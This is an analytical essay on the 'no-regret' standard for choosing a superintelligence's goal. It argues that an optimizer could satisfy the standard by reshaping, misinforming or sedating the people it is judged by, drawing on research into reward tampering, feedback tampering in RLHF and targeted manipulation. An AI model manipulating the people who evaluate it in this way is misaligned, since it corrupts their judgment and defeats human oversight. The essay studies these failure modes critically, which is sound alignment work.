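# Preference-shaping AI that satisfies a no-regret test by preventing regret

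## The no-regret test for choosing a superintelligence's goal

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. It involves both the technical problem of making a system reliably pursue the goal it is given and the question of what that goal should be. If an ordinary system is given a bad goal, its owners can usually retrain it or switch it off. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, might reshape the world around its first goal and resist attempts to change that goal, so its designers may get only one chance to choose it.

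*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes why the choice is hard. People disagree about what the goal should be. Even if they agreed, it would be difficult to find out what people actually want and what an action will lead to. The goal also changes as people's wants and norms change.

One proposed standard for the choice is that nobody should later wish the designers had chosen differently. This is the no-regret test, and "regret" here means a person's later wish that someone had made a different choice. (In online learning, a branch of machine learning, "regret" is the gap between a learner's total score and the score of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, which has nothing to do with anyone's wishes.)

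The standard goes back to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that a superintelligence should do what existing people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had matured together. The AI would model people's minds, estimate how their wishes would develop under those improvements, and act where the improved wishes agree, leaving options open where they diverge. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, which the improved wishes could then rewrite or abolish. More recent authors tend to treat it as a precursor to their own proposals.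 *Positive Alignment* (2026), which makes human flourishing the aim, drops the assumption that flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that CEV has no standard of correctness beyond what humanity would want, so an AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed the deception.

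### Fred and the two boxes

One of Yudkowsky's seven motivations for CEV is that humankind should not "spend the rest of eternity desperately wishing that the programmers had done something differently". He calls this danger "Singularity Regret", after the Singularity, the expected moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In 2004 he complained that no other proposal he had seen for AI morality took it into account. People came to him with four great moral principles to program into an AI, but with no escape clause in case the principles were wrong.

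Earlier in the essay, Yudkowsky uses an example to explain why regret should matter. Fred faces two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a helper for that box. The helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would follow Fred's request, but Yudkowsky's intuition is that it would not help him. He describes the problem in four ways. Fred would be happier with box B. Fred wanted the box with the diamond and picked A only on a guess. Fred would have picked B if he had known the facts. And Fred will predictably wish he had chosen B if he gets A, but will be satisfied if he gets B.

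All four descriptions point to box B because Fred wants a diamond both when he chooses and when he opens the box. Only his knowledge changes in between, so his later wish is good evidence of what he wanted all along.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to a harder case. Fred decides to kill Steve and offers a moral reason, but the real cause is hatred. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred, properly understood, wants. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would treat regret after such a change much like regret after opening the wrong box. The analogy is weaker than it looks, since the horrified Fred has different desires from the Fred who made the decision. We are justified in listening to him because the earlier Fred already believed hatred was no reason to kill, and hoped to outgrow it.

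The no-regret test is appealing partly because it allows for the possibility that an AI's designers may be wrong in ways they cannot yet see. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on the alignment theory website Arbital, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Goals that designers fix today might look just as bad to their descendants. Yudkowsky wanted a design in which "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

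The no-regret test also doesn't require designers to list human values in advance. Yudkowsky counts hundreds of drives in human psychology. If designers managed to copy only ten of them into an AI, it would act with total disregard for the rest, like the robots in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from all pain and distress but leave them no liberty. If designers leave out liberty and people miss it, people will wish for a different choice, and the goal fails the test.

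A thought experiment from Yudkowsky also gives a reason to consult later people rather than present ones. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified, some of them by the abolition of slavery. He expects that something about any good future would horrify people alive now, and he doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future.

### The test stated exactly

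Yudkowsky put the aim in ordinary English and gave no formula. A precise version needs a set of available options, from which the designers choose one, a. Let uᵢ(x | a) be a number for how highly person i ranks option x, by the preferences that i has after the designers have chosen a. Then a passes the no-regret test if, for every person i and every available alternative b,

uᵢ(a | a) ≥ uᵢ(b | a).

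Choice a passes the test if, after it is made, everyone ranks it at least as high as anything else the designers could have done. Only the order of the numbers matters, and a tie is enough to pass.

Economists have a similar rule. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, calls an option regrettable if the chooser strictly prefers another option in the same set, and has the chooser pick from the options that are not regrettable. He distinguishes choosing a regrettable option from having bad luck after a sensible gamble, and from feeling regret, which may be unavoidable. The no-regret test likewise concerns how people rank the options, so someone can feel a pang of regret about an option they gave up and still rank the one they chose first.

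Hammond's rule applies to one chooser with a fixed ranking, so every finite set of options contains at least one that is not regrettable. This is no longer guaranteed once preferences depend on the choice, which the "| a" in the formula allows. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) studied such cases for a single person. In one, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. In another, a person will prefer being single if married and being married if single. Bykvist uses positive numbers for favouring a life, negative numbers for disfavouring it, and zero for neutrality. The table gives his figures for both kinds of case and for a third, in which the person prefers the first life whichever she leads. The last column applies the no-regret test to them.

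| Case | Life the person leads | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 1 | 0 | −2 | passes |
| Career | 2 | 6 | 8 | passes |
| Marriage | 1 | −2 | 0 | fails |
| Marriage | 2 | 8 | 6 | fails |
| Stable preference | 1 | 0 | −2 | passes |
| Stable preference | 2 | 8 | 6 | fails |

In the career case both lives pass, so the test gives no guidance. In the marriage case neither passes, although the person has to live one of them. The stable case is perhaps the most troubling. Only life 1 passes, yet the person is neutral about life 1 while leading it and would favour life 2 while leading that. Bykvist concludes that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, and that their attitude to a life they never lead is irrelevant to how good that life is for them. If he is right, the no-regret test relies on irrelevant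 attitudes, because every comparison in it includes the person's attitude to a life they are not leading. Even if he is wrong, a person can pass the test without favouring the life they have.

The formula also leaves the designers to decide several things, including who counts as "every person". CEV starts from the people alive when the AI is launched. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. It adds that those people's improved wishes can bring in animals or the dead if that turns out to be right. A commenter on the page replied that many other boundaries are just as plausible, including one that gives weight to future generations.

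The choice of goal also affects which people will be born, which raises a problem beyond fairness. If the designers count whoever is alive after a, people who exist only because of a have some reason to be glad of it, while people who would have existed only under b cannot object. An option that leaves nobody alive passes automatically, because no one is left to prefer another. Bykvist avoids this problem by excluding possible worlds in which the person does not exist. Designers of a superintelligence cannot do that, and would at least need a separate requirement that people survive.

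Unanimity is also very demanding. In Yudkowsky's essay, a character called Dennis thinks he should own the world. He will regret any choice that doesn't give it to him, and nearly everyone else will regret giving it to him, so no option can pass the strict test while they all keep their present preferences. A looser test could tolerate some regret, or weigh strong regrets more heavily than weak ones, but then someone has to set the weights.

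The test's result depends on when it is applied, because people can regret a choice after five years and endorse it after fifty. "The rest of eternity" suggests that people should never regret the choice, which nobody can check in advance. Großmann shows that with an open time horizon, any judgment based on eventual consequences can change. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have seemed aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, people judging by results would have to relabel the system as misaligned.

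The test also depends on what people know when they look back. Fred regrets taking box A because he opens it. If the box stays shut and he goes on believing he owns a diamond, he has no regret, and the helper who gave him the wrong box passes. Designers can prevent this by using the ranking Fred would have if he knew the facts. This is straightforward for a single box, but an informed ranking of a superintelligence's goal requires an account of how the world would have gone under a different goal, and the AI may be the only one able to provide it.

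### Comparing goals with the test, or building it into the AI

Designers could use the no-regret test to compare candidate goals before they build anything, or they could make passing the test part of the AI's goal. The 2004 essay takes the first approach. Yudkowsky cites future regret as a reason to prefer CEV to a fixed list of principles, and the AI he describes would then pursue CEV. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because an AI following CEV would also predict what people will come to regret and hold back accordingly. But it would predict the regrets of idealized versions of present people, and whether that protects CEV from the problem described below is a separate question.

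In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose building a version of the test into the AI. They model a person's preferences as changing while the person interacts with it. One of their conditions, "reflective endorsement", measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events up to some final time, judged by the preferences they hold at that time. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would prefer some readily available revision of events. The AI may follow a plan only if this measure stays below a set tolerance. Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this condition alone. Their AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being within several limits, which they want to include protection against manipulation.

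Designers who use the test to compare a handful of goals can notice that one passes for a bad reason and reject it. An optimizer, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on a given standard, has no reason to reject an action that way unless the standard gives it one. If the standard is the no-regret test, any action that removes the regret satisfies it. Designers who apply the test themselves may still select a goal that passes only because of what an AI pursuing it would do to people.

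Fred would go on wanting a diamond whichever box his helper handed him, but a superintelligence would affect what people read, whom they meet and how they live, and through these what they want. Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem in 2004, when he wrote that the output of CEV would be one of the major forces shaping the future it was supposed to take into account, and that he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion. Arbital rejects asking an AI what civilization will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI itself affects the answer. Großmann uses "performative target shift" for the general effect of an AI's actions on the preferences by which people evaluate its later behaviour.

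*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with Alice, a person whom an AI has influenced. If Alice would have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative before it began, it is unclear whether we should call the AI aligned. The no-regret test depends only on what Alice thinks afterwards. This leaves open whether a lack of regret still counts in favour of a choice that also determines what its judges will prefer.

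## How an AI can pass the test by changing the people who are asked

Suppose Fred's helper is told only to make sure Fred doesn't end up wishing he had the other box. The helper can give him the box with the diamond, or give him the empty box and talk him out of caring about diamonds. The second option is regret prevention, which means passing the no-regret test by changing the people whose answers count instead of giving them what they had reason to want. Most human helpers would find this more trouble than giving Fred the diamond, and would think it a poor way to treat him. A superintelligence may find it little trouble, and the test doesn't penalize treating Fred this way.

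### The argument premise by premise

The case for expecting regret prevention from a powerful AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The no-regret test counts the preferences that people have after the choice, and no others.
2. Those preferences depend partly on what the AI does.
3. A powerful optimizer can predict how its actions will change people's preferences, and can choose its actions accordingly.
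4. Changing people's preferences is sometimes an easier way to remove regret than providing what they wanted, and is sometimes the only way.
5. So an optimizer that has only the test to satisfy may satisfy it by preference shaping, which means acting so that people come to have different preferences from those they would otherwise have had.

The claim about later preferences is true by definition, because the test's formula leaves out what people wanted beforehand. Designers could add those earlier preferences, but the test would then lose much of its appeal, because the Americans of 1800 could again veto the America of 2000.

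It is also hard to deny that an AI can affect what people prefer. Micah Carroll and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that marketing, political campaigning, therapy and teaching all depend on people being open to influence. Kanwal and Tran go further, claiming that people construct their preferences through interaction rather than merely revealing them. The argument requires only that an AI can change some preferences enough to alter how people rank the choice they are looking back on.

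Whether an AI would use this ability depends on whether doing so improves its results. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) considers a social media algorithm that selects posts to maximize clicks. The algorithm may have an incentive to control users' opinions if the posts change those opinions and the opinions affect how much people click. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on what such an algorithm changes to get its reward: "The state of the world in this case is your brain." An AI built to pass the no-regret test meets both conditions, because its actions affect people's preferences and the test measures only those preferences.

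Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem for systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Such a system might interfere with whatever produces the reward instead of doing its task. They argue that people can see how this would raise the reward, so an advanced learning system could in principle discover it too. It might not need sophisticated reasoning about causes, since a system that tries many ways of talking to people and keeps those that leave them content could learn to manipulate them without any representation of manipulation. But Everitt and colleagues also warn that a causal link between an AI's actions and its reward shows only that interference could increase the reward, and that whether it does depends on the particular case.

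Some evidence on AI's ability to steer people comes from *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), which reports on research at the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. AI systems beat humans at deception, and frontier models showed increases of 12 to 16 percentage points in persuasion. Persuading someone on one question is a much smaller change than altering what they want out of life, so these results support the premise only for fairly small changes. But a superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than these models, and it would also have years to work and tools other than conversation.

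The remaining claim is that changing people is sometimes easier than satisfying them. Researchers have studied this most in recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the problem as an incentive for these systems to move users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues give an example that involves no persuasion, adapted from *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup. The person can put onions in the pot or carry finished soups to the counter, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one trip to the counter, so someone who loves adding onions gets three enjoyable moments per soup, while someone who loves carrying gets one. If the person starts out caring only about carrying,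 a robot that tries to maximize their enjoyment has a reason to block the plates until they give up and fetch onions. In the model, one onion shifts half of the person's liking to onions, and three onions shift seven-eighths of it. The gain is small, at most two points on a soup worth 25, but the robot loses almost nothing by blocking the plates.

In other cases, ordinary help is not enough. Yudkowsky's Dennis wants to own the world, and nearly everyone else objects. No option passes the strict test as long as that is true, so an AI that has to find a passing option must change what Dennis or everyone else wants.

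It follows only that an optimizer *may* shape preferences. If several actions pass the test, it gives no reason to prefer one over another, so the AI's choice will depend on its other goals, the resources each action requires, or which passing action it finds first.

### Four ways to prevent regret

An AI can prevent regret in at least four ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

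An AI can also change what people want. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it does that and supports a diet of fast food. She ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did.

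An AI can keep people from learning what they lost, as when Fred never opens the empty box. Alice's assistant also did this if it soothed her by playing down the medical risks. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction for machines. In their running example, a system earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. The system could alter its reward function so that rocks count as diamonds, which corresponds to changing what a person wants. It could also interfere with the information the function receives so that rocks look like diamonds, which corresponds to keeping the person ignorant.

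An AI could also weaken people's ability to compare options by keeping them too busy or too sedated to think about alternatives, or by getting them used to leaving such questions to the AI. Everitt and colleagues mention an experiment from the 1950s in which researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that activated it, and forgot to eat and sleep. A rat in that state has no complaint about the experiment because it has no opinion of it. A person who can no longer rank the options doesn't satisfy the test's formula, which needs a ranking, but does satisfy the plain-English version, because they don't wish for anything else.

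Finally, an AI could influence who exists to be asked. A requirement that people survive would rule out the extreme case, killing everyone, but slower methods are harder to exclude. An AI that affects where people live, whom they meet and how many children they have will also affect who is alive in a hundred years. Contented communities could grow relative to discontented ones without anyone changing their mind or dying early. Similarly, if a website surveys only its current members, average satisfaction rises when unhappy members leave.

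Designers could deal with ignorance by using the ranking people would have if they knew the facts. They could also require that people remain able to think clearly, and decide before the AI starts whose preferences count. These measures might be difficult to carry out, but each addresses a definite problem. None of them would help if Alice knows the medical facts, thinks clearly and was there from the start, but now wants something else.

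### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Standard AI models don't allow for this kind of change. In a Markov decision process, the AI takes an action and the world moves from one state to another. A fixed reward function scores each step with a number for how good the action or outcome is. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. In their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the function depends on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action, the state of the world and the current θ determine the probability of each possible next state and next θ, so the AI can change the reward function used to score it.

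The model deliberately does not separate preferences from beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a change of belief a change in someone's reward function. But current methods for learning what people want cannot reliably separate preferences from beliefs and moods, so in practice someone the AI has misled can look the same as someone who now wants something different.

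They say an AI influences someone if that person's θ follows a different course than it would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so an AI can have an incentive in this sense without planning to change anyone.

Their main example is about Bob. At each step the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob never wants the AI to show him conspiracy theories, even when he believes in them, and scores each showing −100. Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even when he has stopped believing in them, and scores each showing +100. Doing nothing counts as 0.

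Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, θ₀, and the AI shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row. His states after the first, second and third showings, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, are all influenced. The total score depends on which state Bob is in when he scores.

| Preferences used for scoring | First showing | Second showing | Third showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (θ₀ throughout) | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
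| At each moment (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂) | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Final (θ₃ throughout) | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

If the AI does nothing, Bob stays in his natural state and the total is 0 by all three methods. So scoring by his initial preferences favours leaving him alone, and the other two methods favour turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

With n showings, the total is −100n by Bob's initial preferences and 100n by his final ones. Scoring each showing by his preferences at the time gives −100 for the first and +100 for each of the others, for a total of 100(n − 2). By this method, influence has a negative score with one showing, zero with two and a positive score with three or more, whereas by his final preferences its score is positive even with one.

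A critic might object that if natural Bob is horrified at the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist for years, he should give the first showing a score much worse than −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets natural Bob choose his number to outweigh influenced Bob's, and that influenced Bob could then raise his own number in reply, and so on without end. They also doubt that anyone can meaningfully add up the scores of a person's different selves, which scoring at each moment requires. Their answer is reasonable, though it doesn't show that −100 is the right figure. But the figure matters little for the no-regret test. If natural Bob's score for the first showing were −10,000, an AI that scored by his preferences at each moment would need 102 showings to come out ahead, while an AI that scored by his final preferences would still need only one.

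### Why final approval gives an AI "carte blanche"

Scoring everything an AI did by the preferences people hold at the end is the final-reward objective. For Bob's three steps, with R(a | θ) as the number that Bob in state θ gives to action a, it is

R(a₀ | θ₃) + R(a₁ | θ₃) + R(a₂ | θ₃).

The case for the final-reward objective, which scores an AI by people's preferences at the end, is close to the case for the no-regret test. People's wants and judgments usually become more refined with time, so it seems sensible to trust the latest ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including scoring by initial preferences and by preferences at each moment, and judge the final-reward objective the most susceptible to influence. They call it "carte blanche" because earlier evaluations don't count. An AI scored by people's preferences at each moment loses some reward whenever it acts against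 them, even if it later makes up the loss. Under the final-reward objective it loses none, however strongly people objected, provided that they no longer object at the end.

Carroll and colleagues link this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training chatbots. Usually, people compare responses and choose the ones they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. People judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so a chatbot can get a better score by writing a better response or by making the reader view its response more favourably. Carroll and colleagues mention flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as ways to influence the reader. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term "feedback tampering"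 for an AI that manipulates a person into giving it more positive feedback.

The comparison between RLHF and the final-reward objective is loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that every word of a response might shift the reader's preferences, and that the reader returns to the same starting point before judging the next response. If we treat a whole response as a single step, ordinary RLHF looks more like an objective that considers only the next step. The feedback also often comes from paid annotators, in which case the chatbot has an incentive to influence them rather than its eventual users. The comparison is much closer for a chatbot trained on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give a whole conversation when it ends.

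### A pass mark and a score

Designers can use the no-regret test as a pass mark that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, or as a score for the AI to maximize. The two uses affect Bob differently.

With two possible actions at each of three steps, the AI has eight possible plans. Bob's state at the end depends only on the last action. If the last action is to do nothing, he ends up as natural Bob, who has no regret only if the AI never showed him a conspiracy theory. If the last action is to show him one, he ends up as influenced Bob, who has no regret only if the AI showed him one at every step. So two of the eight plans pass the test, leaving Bob alone throughout and influencing him throughout, and the test gives no reason to choose one over the other. A plan that influences Bob once and then lets him recover fails, because the recovered Bob wishes it hadn't happened. Once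 the AI has influenced Bob at the first step, it can pass only by influencing him at every later step.

Kanwal and Tran describe the general problem. If we check only whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied, we can't tell an AI that respects their agency from one that gets them to comply by shaping what they want.

Rejecting every plan that changes someone would be too simple a fix. Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer can either nudge Diana to work out or leave her alone while she is tired and scrolling on the couch. Diana doesn't want the nudge when she is tired, but once energized she wants it and thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would hesitate about Diana, and some would say that her energized self is a better guide to what she really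 wants. If the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no general formula applied to the numbers in these stories can get both cases right, because the numbers are the same.

Now suppose the AI maximizes final approval instead. Influencing Bob scores 300 and leaving him alone scores 0, although he has no regret either way. The scores differ because Bob ends up enthusiastic about what the AI did if it influences him, but merely has no complaints if it leaves him alone. If the AI had to minimize the amount of regret, both plans would score zero and tie again. So designers who care only about avoiding regret have a good reason not to reward enthusiasm.

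But a pass mark can also favour influence. If the population includes Dennis, an AI that leaves everyone's preferences alone fails the test. An AI may also have another goal and have to pass the test while pursuing it. Suppose designers tell an AI to run an economy as productively as possible, provided that nobody later regrets how it did so. If the most productive arrangement involves long hours of dull work, the AI can meet the condition by giving up some output, or it can keep the output by getting people to like dull work. Such conflicts should be less common in Kanwal and Tran's design, where the goal is people's own well-being.

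### Whether anyone would give an AI so crude a goal

One objection is that no competent team would build a superintelligence guided only by the no-regret test. This may be true. The argument above is about the test used alone and doesn't show that the test would do harm as one condition among several.

However, developers do seem to train AI systems on quite crude signals of approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one example. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a response and select a "Love" reaction. The developers trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had received this reaction, to predict when users would give one. They observed that the reactions tend to occur in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a conversation on a positive note. Training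 a chatbot on this signal alone would reward it for making people feel warmly toward it, whether or not it had helped them.

The Meta developers combined the signal with a reward model for helpfulness, trained on the preferences of expert annotators, and another that penalizes harmful responses. This supports the objection to some extent. But feedback from other people is a reliable check on manipulation only if they can recognize it, and *Alignment of Language Agents* points out that someone who evaluates an AI's language may be manipulated by it.

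Collecting feedback later also has advantages. *RLHS* (2025) considers chatbots that advise people on decisions such as what to buy. If users rate the advice immediately, the chatbot can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic about the product. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the purchase and collecting the rating only once the user has seen whether the product meets their needs. Overselling a product that disappoints then no longer earns the chatbot a good rating. This should work well when the user wants the same thing before and after the purchase, as Fred does with his diamond. But if the chatbot could also change what the user wants from the product, a later rating would give it more time to do so.

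Developers can also train a model on a crude goal after training it on a more careful one. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers took a model that already had safety training and trained it further to get thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Its ratings went up, but it also behaved harmfully in rare cases.

### Whether changing people costs too much

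Another objection is that giving people what they want is usually easier than changing what they want. This is true of many ordinary requests. If the helper has both boxes, handing Fred the right one takes a second, while talking him out of wanting diamonds could take years.

Over a long period, changing a person's preferences can become the better option for an AI, because it may need to change them only once but would have to keep satisfying them indefinitely. Suppose that an AI loses 1,000 points by changing someone's preferences, then gains one extra point a day. After 1,000 days it has made up the loss, and each later day puts it further ahead.

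Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, assuming that the person has two possible reward functions, that chance plays no part, and that the person cannot change back. If the AI can achieve a higher long-run average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough period includes the change. This is because bringing about the change takes a fixed number of steps, so the score lost during them is limited, while the gain from the higher average keeps growing and eventually exceeds that loss.

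The theorem applies when the AI is scored by people's preferences at each moment, so their initial objections do count against it. Its assumptions are strong, since real people can change in many ways and often change back, as Bob does when the AI stops. But a superintelligence planning for the whole future would have about as long a period as possible to work with, so even a small daily advantage could justify a large initial effort.

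An AI could also give most people what they want and change the rest. The no-regret test requires that everyone be free of regret, but the AI can use whichever method is easier for each person. It would have most reason to change people whose wishes are hard to satisfy and who are easy to influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), the paper behind Carroll's talk, suggests that if even a very small fraction of users give feedback that an AI can exploit, training may produce manipulation aimed at those users.

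Planning over a longer period sometimes discourages influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system shows people clickbait. They click on it, become disillusioned, and value the system's recommendations less from then on. A system that plans only one step ahead shows the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead stops. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning. Under the final-reward objective, the system also avoids clickbait in this example, because disillusioned users look back on it with displeasure. An AI that aims for final approval therefore has a reason to avoid influence that people come to resent, but not influence that they come to welcome.

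## Adaptive preferences: contentment shaped by what people can have

In a fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and walks away without complaint. Social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) made the fox a standard example in philosophy. Elster considers a utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody bars him from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get them, and Elster thinks this makes it hard to justify the arrangement by pointing to what the fox wants.

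Someone who keeps the grapes from the fox also passes the no-regret test, because once the fox has changed his mind, he ranks going without the grapes at least as high as eating them. Nobody had to talk him out of wanting the grapes, whereas Fred's helper would have to talk Fred out of wanting a diamond.

### What counts as an adaptive preference

An adaptive preference, in Elster's sense, is one that has changed to fit what a person can get, without the person deciding to change it. Wanting many things one can't have causes tension, which the mind relieves by valuing those things less. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats this as one type of a broader phenomenon in which people feel better off than their objective circumstances warrant.

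Elster distinguishes adaptation from several similar processes. Suppose someone misses a promotion they badly wanted. If they come to feel that the top job isn't worth having, their preference has adapted. If they decide that their superiors fear their ability, that is wishful thinking, which changes their belief about the situation but not their ambition. They might also see why they are frustrated and set out to enjoy the free time that the lesser job leaves them. Elster calls this character planning and regards it much more favourably. The Stoics and Buddhists recommended it, and it can make a person happier without reducing their autonomy. It also tends to make people value what they have more, whereas adaptation tends to make them devalue what they lack and often leaves them meeker than their circumstances require.

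Learning changes preferences too. A farm labourer who dreads the city may move there and come to like it, either because he now knows what both lives involve or because he just got used to the one he has. To tell which, Elster imagines sending him back to the farm. His new preference should survive the return if he learned something, but if he only got used to the city, he will get used to the farm again. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since a preference can also be irreversible because of addiction.

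He also proposes, tentatively, a formal condition. Suppose a person might face either of two sets of options, S₁ and S₂. Write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y when facing S₁, and x P₂ y if they strictly prefer x to y when facing S₂. The person's preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A change in what someone can have may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it shouldn't reverse a preference. If the fox liked raspberries better than strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to prefer strawberries. Elster's harsher example is a free civilian who would most like to remain a civilian, but would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard there. Once he is inside the camp and can no longer be a civilian, he comes to rank being a guard first, being a civilian second and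 being a prisoner last, so losing one option has reversed his ranking of the other two.

Elster's condition gives the right answer about Bob, whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist, because he goes from strictly preferring that the AI leave him alone to strictly preferring that it doesn't. However, it gives the same answer about Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer's nudges until she has had one. The AI removes no options in either story, so neither is the kind of case Elster wrote the condition for.

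A bigger gap is that an AI could make Fred indifferent between a diamond and an empty box and still satisfy Elster's condition, because indifference is not a reversal. It would also pass the no-regret test, because the test allows ties. An AI could even reverse a preference by first making the person indifferent, and designers who compared each stage only with the one before would not notice the reversal.

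### Which category fits a preference-shaping AI

An AI that deliberately shapes preferences fits best under manipulation by other people, which Elster distinguishes from adaptation because adaptation starts within the person. He thinks we can condemn manipulation outright for violating autonomy, but he doubts that it explains much of why oppressed people accept their rulers. In his view, rulers who try to produce devotion directly tend to fail, and they get it only as a by-product of other actions. He thinks subjects come to want little because wanting more is painful, though this also suits their rulers.

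Those doubts are about human rulers. A superintelligence that can predict how its actions will change people has no obvious reason to share those rulers' limitations. It could also use adaptation as a tool. In the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, the robot blocks the plates and waits, without trying to persuade its partner to like fetching onions. The partner adapts for the usual reasons, but the robot blocks the plates only because its objective rewards the adaptation that follows. So designers who look for persuasion, flattery and lies may miss an AI that shapes preferences mostly by deciding what is available.

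A check for learning would also be easier to fool than it looks. Elster treats the reversal of a preference change as a sign that the person got used to something rather than learned. Bob returns to his natural state when the AI stops, so by this sign he has only got used to conspiracy theories. An AI that changed him permanently would appear to have taught him something.

Elster suggests another test for adaptation. If someone wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows they are also free not to do it, then necessity didn't shape the want. Designers could require an AI to keep alternatives open and make sure people know about them. This would rule out the blocked plates, but Elster himself says the test doesn't exclude other influences on the want. An AI could therefore leave every alternative open and make all but one unattractive.

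Elster concludes that we can't judge preferences without asking how they came about. The no-regret test leaves this out because it uses only people's final ranking of the options. Preventing regret can also destroy evidence of how preferences formed. Elster argues that people who want many things they can't have are less likely to have wants shaped by their circumstances, because adaptation would have removed some of those wants. He is also suspicious of unanimity, since dissenters often conform just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing. He would therefore have reason to investigate a world in which nobody wants anything different.

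### Frustration as the price of wanting more

Elster's main historical example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He imagines a pre-industrial society x, an industrial society y, and a richer society z in which people enjoy more of the benefits of industry. People in x have modest wants and think x is the best of the three. Industry raises their income, but their wants rise faster. In y they rank z first, y second and x last, and they are less satisfied than they were in x. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction must therefore recommend staying in x. Elster finds this unacceptable. He writes that "we do not want to solve social problems by issuing vast doses of tranquillisers," and he doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy.

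The no-regret test leads to much the same recommendation. If all three societies are available, x passes and y fails, because people in y wish they had z. An AI guided only by the test has a reason to keep people in x, where they have never learned to want more. If only x and y are available, both pass.

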